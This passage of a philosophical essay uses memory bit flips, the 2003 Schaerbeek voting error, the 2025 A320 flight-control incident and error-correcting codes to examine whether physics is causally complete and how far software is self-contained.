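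Ellis and Drossel don't predict such an anomaly. If someone found one, it would at first be evidence only against the Core Theory, because the complete physical state might still determine what the electrons did. Completeness itself would fail if, for instance, the bank's computer paid out more often than an atom-for-atom duplicate in the same physical surroundings, only because a customer had once deposited money there. Nobody can build such an exact duplicate, so in practice the evidence against completeness would be an anomaly for which physicists had repeatedly failed to find a physical cause.

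## Hardware faults in deployed computers

Computers in ordinary use sometimes produce results that neither the user's actions nor a complete history of the programs and data can explain. The usual explanation is that a bit changed without an instruction to change it.

### How a stored bit flips

A memory cell might realistically hold its bit on a 10-femtofarad capacitor charged to one volt, which stores about 60,000 electrons' worth of charge. A fast charged particle passing through silicon frees roughly one electron for every 3.6 electronvolts of energy it loses, so a particle that loses a million electronvolts frees about 280,000 electrons. If enough of these electrons reach the capacitor, its voltage falls below the level that the chip reads as a 1.

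Some of these particles come from radioactive atoms in the chip's packaging, and others come from space. According to ESA's *When the Sun disrupts flight*, particles from the Sun can set off cascades of secondary particles in the atmosphere, and cosmic rays also arrive from distant supernovae. The cascades include neutrons, which have no charge but can hit a silicon nucleus, which then recoils and frees electrons.

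A bit can also flip because a circuit is marginal, meaning that it only just works. Suppose the voltage at a gate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 millivolts. If the signal averages 0.3 volts above the threshold, the chance of an error per operation is about 4 in $10^{51}$. If a manufacturing defect cuts that margin to 0.1 volts, the chance rises to about 3 in 10 million, and a gate that operates a billion times a second makes nearly 300 errors a second.

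Suppose the bank's computer holds a balance of 120, or 01111000, and the memory cell for the 64 bit loses its charge overnight. The memory now holds 00111000, or 56. In the morning the customer tries to withdraw 80 and the machine refuses, although no program or customer has changed the balance. The bank's records show deposits and withdrawals that leave a balance of 120, so by the program's rule the machine should have paid.

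The program still explains part of what happened. It correctly refused to pay because memory held 56, and its rule of paying at 80 or above never failed. The flip violated the assumption that a stored number stays the same until an instruction changes it. Someone who knew about the flip could again use the program to predict everything that followed.

### The 4,096 extra votes

On the evening of 18 May 2003, officials in Schaerbeek, a district of Brussels, noticed that a candidate had received more preference votes than the candidate's entire list had received votes. The Collège d'experts' *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003) describes the investigation by the panel that oversaw electronic voting. Investigators traced the error to one polling station, recounted its votes from the magnetic cards that voters had used, and found a difference of 4,096 votes.

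The experts tested the polling station's computer but found no hardware fault and couldn't reproduce the error. They also read the relevant source code, which set each candidate's counter to zero in the morning and added up the stored votes when the polls closed. They found no instruction that could have caused the error and no second count that would have detected it. They concluded that a bit in the computer's memory had "very probably" flipped spontaneously. They didn't say what flipped it, so a cosmic ray is only one possibility.

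The number 4,096 is itself evidence for a single flip, because it equals $2^{12}$, the value of the 13th bit of a binary counter. Only 13 of the numbers from 1 to 5,000 are powers of two, so a miscount of some other kind would probably not have produced one. If the true total was below 4,096, the 13th bit should have been 0, and changing it to 1 would have added 4,096 whether the bit flipped before or after the program counted the votes.

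To explain the error, we need both a physical event and the binary code. The program had no step that added 4,096 votes, so the steps it ran can't explain why the total was wrong. But we can't work out how many votes the candidate gained from the charge in one memory cell alone. Some computers instead store numbers one decimal digit at a time, using four bits for each digit. In such a counter, the 13th bit belongs to the thousands digit, so the same flip would have added 1,000 votes.

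A complete physical description of the computer would also determine the printed total, but only someone who read the charges as numbers would find 4,096 extra votes in that description. The officials, too, found the error by comparing numbers of votes. If the fifth bit had flipped instead, the candidate would have gained 16 votes, and perhaps nobody would have noticed.

### The Airbus A320 recall

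On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a website that reproduces findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, the nose-down movement lasted 4–5 seconds. It probably happened as control switched between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll.

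Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 6,000 jets might need a fix. Regulators told airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA estimated that about 550 US aircraft might need this work, at three hours of labour each.

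The fault depended on the software as well as the hardware. AeroMorning reports that Airbus found the vulnerability in one type of ELAC running software version L104, and that earlier versions on the same hardware did not have it. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how software can make such a difference. For the landing gear of the larger A380, Daniels and colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, so the program could detect a bit flip in one copy and restore the right value from another. Daniels suspects that L104 lacked enough protection of this kind, but adds that outsiders can "only guess" at the cause of the incident.

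It's also unclear whether radiation was involved on that flight. Two radiation specialists quoted in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025) found the word "intense" puzzling, because radiation at that altitude was normal on 30 October. The largest solar event of its kind for 20 years came on 11 November, when radiation briefly reached almost ten times its normal level. Clive Dyer, one of the two specialists, has suggested that a cosmic ray flipped a bit on the JetBlue flight, according to Asianet Newsable.

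SIDC's *Single event upset* cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory during the November storm. At that rate, a bit in any particular eight-bit number would flip about once in 1,900 years, but a computer with a gigabyte of memory would have one error every minute.

AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers who are suing the two companies blame a known problem with switching between ELACs. Their claim could be compatible with a flipped bit, since corrupted data might cause a computer to hand over control. In July 2026, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) from EASA, the European regulator, still called an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and didn't mention radiation. So there is good evidence that Airbus considered the software vulnerable to corrupted data, but no evidence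 has yet established that a particle flipped a bit on the JetBlue flight.

### Error rates in large fleets

The best recent figures come from data centres, where companies run enough chips to observe rare faults. Some faults stop a program, while others cause silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally but gives a wrong result. *RangeGuard* (2026) and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) report figures for chips used in AI. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports data from Google's fleet.

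| What went wrong | Rate | How researchers measured it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in Huawei's AI accelerators | Mean of 35 per device per month | Study of 15,000 devices over two years | *RangeGuard* |
| Memory errors that stopped Meta's training of Llama 3 and that the hardware couldn't correct | 72 in 54 days on 16,384 processors, or one every 18 hours | Count of unexpected interruptions | *RangeGuard* |
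| Silent corruption in the same training run | Six interruptions in 54 days | Count of unplanned interruptions | *LLM-PRISM* |
| Silent corruption in Google's training of Gemini | One event every week or two | Google's estimate | *LLM-PRISM* |
| Google chips that silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects | About 1,000 per million | Extensive testing of suspect chips | Mitra and colleagues |
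| Wrong results from processors already known to be defective | Median of one every 51 days of checking | Repeated test programs | Mitra and colleagues |
| Wrong results from AI accelerators already known to be defective | Median of one every 45 days of checking | Checks on 1 per cent of the running time of thousands of training jobs | Mitra and colleagues |

These figures measure different things. One permanent fault can cause many memory errors, so a mean of 35 a month doesn't imply that a typical device has 35. The Llama figures include only errors that interrupted training. If 1 in 1,000 of the processors that trained Llama had been defective and made errors as often as Google's defective accelerators, they would have produced about 20 wrong results in 54 days. Google's figure for defective chips is a lower bound, because its tests miss some.

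Most of these errors probably have causes other than cosmic rays. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, 2024) compared memory errors in two computing clusters with cosmic-ray levels and found no sign of any influence. Both clusters were 100 metres above sea level, so the result may not apply on mountains or in aircraft. *Cerberus* (2026) notes that as memory cells shrink, lasting or recurring faults from wear and manufacturing variation increasingly outnumber one-off flips.

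Mitra and colleagues found that the same defective chips go wrong repeatedly, though not every time they run the same program, because their voltage, temperature and internal state vary. Engineers may spend a long time looking for a bug in software that has none. It can take experts several months to prove that a chip is defective. When Google returned selected chips to their manufacturers, they couldn't reproduce the fault in 36 per cent of them.

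### How error correction works

Gates tolerate small voltage errors, but if a memory cell loses its charge, the next gate passes on the wrong value as reliably as it would the right one. Engineers therefore store extra bits computed from the data.

An eight-bit balance needs four extra bits, called check bits, to correct any single flip. Each check bit covers some of the data bits, and the computer sets it so that the group, including the check bit, has an even number of 1s. For a balance of 120, the check bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1.

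| Check bit | Data bits it covers | Value when the balance is 120 | Is the number of 1s still even after the 64 is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128, 64, 16, 8, 2 | 1 | No |
| B | 128, 32, 16, 4, 2 | 0 | Yes |
| C | 64, 32, 16, 1 | 1 | No |
| D | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 1 | Yes |

Only the bit for 64 belongs to groups A and C and no others, so the computer changes that bit back. The program never receives the wrong balance, and the customer gets the money.

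By adding the code, engineers have deliberately increased the multiple realisability of the balance, since more physical states now count as a balance of 120. The correct 12-bit pattern and the 12 patterns that differ from it by one bit all read as 120. Losing the bit worth 64 would otherwise change the balance, but with the code it changes only which physical state realises it.

This protection can fail when two bits flip. If the cells for 64 and 32 both lose their charge, the stored number drops to 24. Checks A and B then fail, just as they would if the bit for 128 had flipped, so the computer wrongly "corrects" 24 to 152. One more check bit, covering the whole pattern, lets the computer recognise that two bits have flipped, though it can't tell which two. Cisco says that an error its servers can't correct usually makes the processor crash or hang. For a bank, either is probably better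 than paying out money based on a false balance.

Larger memories often add 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, making a 72-bit word. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) studies how reading one row of memory can flip bits in nearby rows. If flips were independent, then at the worst error rate in its experiments about 1 in 180 of these words would contain a flip and about 1 in 68,000 would contain two. In practice, flips are often not independent. *Cerberus* reports that errors in recent memory chips tend to come in clusters of up to 16 bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in the gates of a data-centre processor, and single flips made up less than 40 per cent of the resulting bit-flip events.

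Memory codes also can't catch a mistake in a calculation. If a defective processor subtracts 80 from 120 and gets 41, the memory will store 41 with the correct check bits for 41. Aircraft designers deal with this by having several computers do the same calculation and compare results. Mitra and colleagues say such duplication uses too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary data centres.

### Programs, particles and completeness

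Ellis and Drossel say that logical branching governs physical branching. But when the memory cell for 64 loses its charge, a physical event sends the program down the refusal branch. Someone who thinks microphysics is more fundamental can point out that the same laws govern the electrons in the normal withdrawal and the faulty one, while the program's account has an exception that only the hardware explains. Software is therefore only approximately self-contained, in the terms of Rosas and colleagues, because inspecting a weak memory cell could improve a prediction of the next balance.

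Ellis and Drossel could answer that the system's design determines whether the particle matters. A strike that changes a payment in one computer has no effect on payments in another that corrects errors. The A320's older software was safer on the same hardware. But check bits are also charges, and the circuits that use them need power. Most of what individual electrons do doesn't affect the program because other electrons, in circuits people designed to correct errors, keep correcting the results.

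Faults also give some support to the view that physics is complete and the balance is still a cause. A particle strike is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, since it changes the stored number for reasons unrelated to the customer's request or the bank's rules. The machine then does not pay out. But the strike, like the technician's overwriting, also changes the charges.

None of this tests completeness, because both those who defend it and those who reject it can accept every error rate in the table. A flip caused by a particle or a weak circuit has a physical cause, or at least a probability fixed by physical conditions, even if the particle comes from outside the computer. Unexplained faults aren't evidence against completeness either, because nobody had a full record of the physical conditions in which they occurred. Running for years without an error is also what physics would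 lead us to expect of a computer with good margins and error correction.
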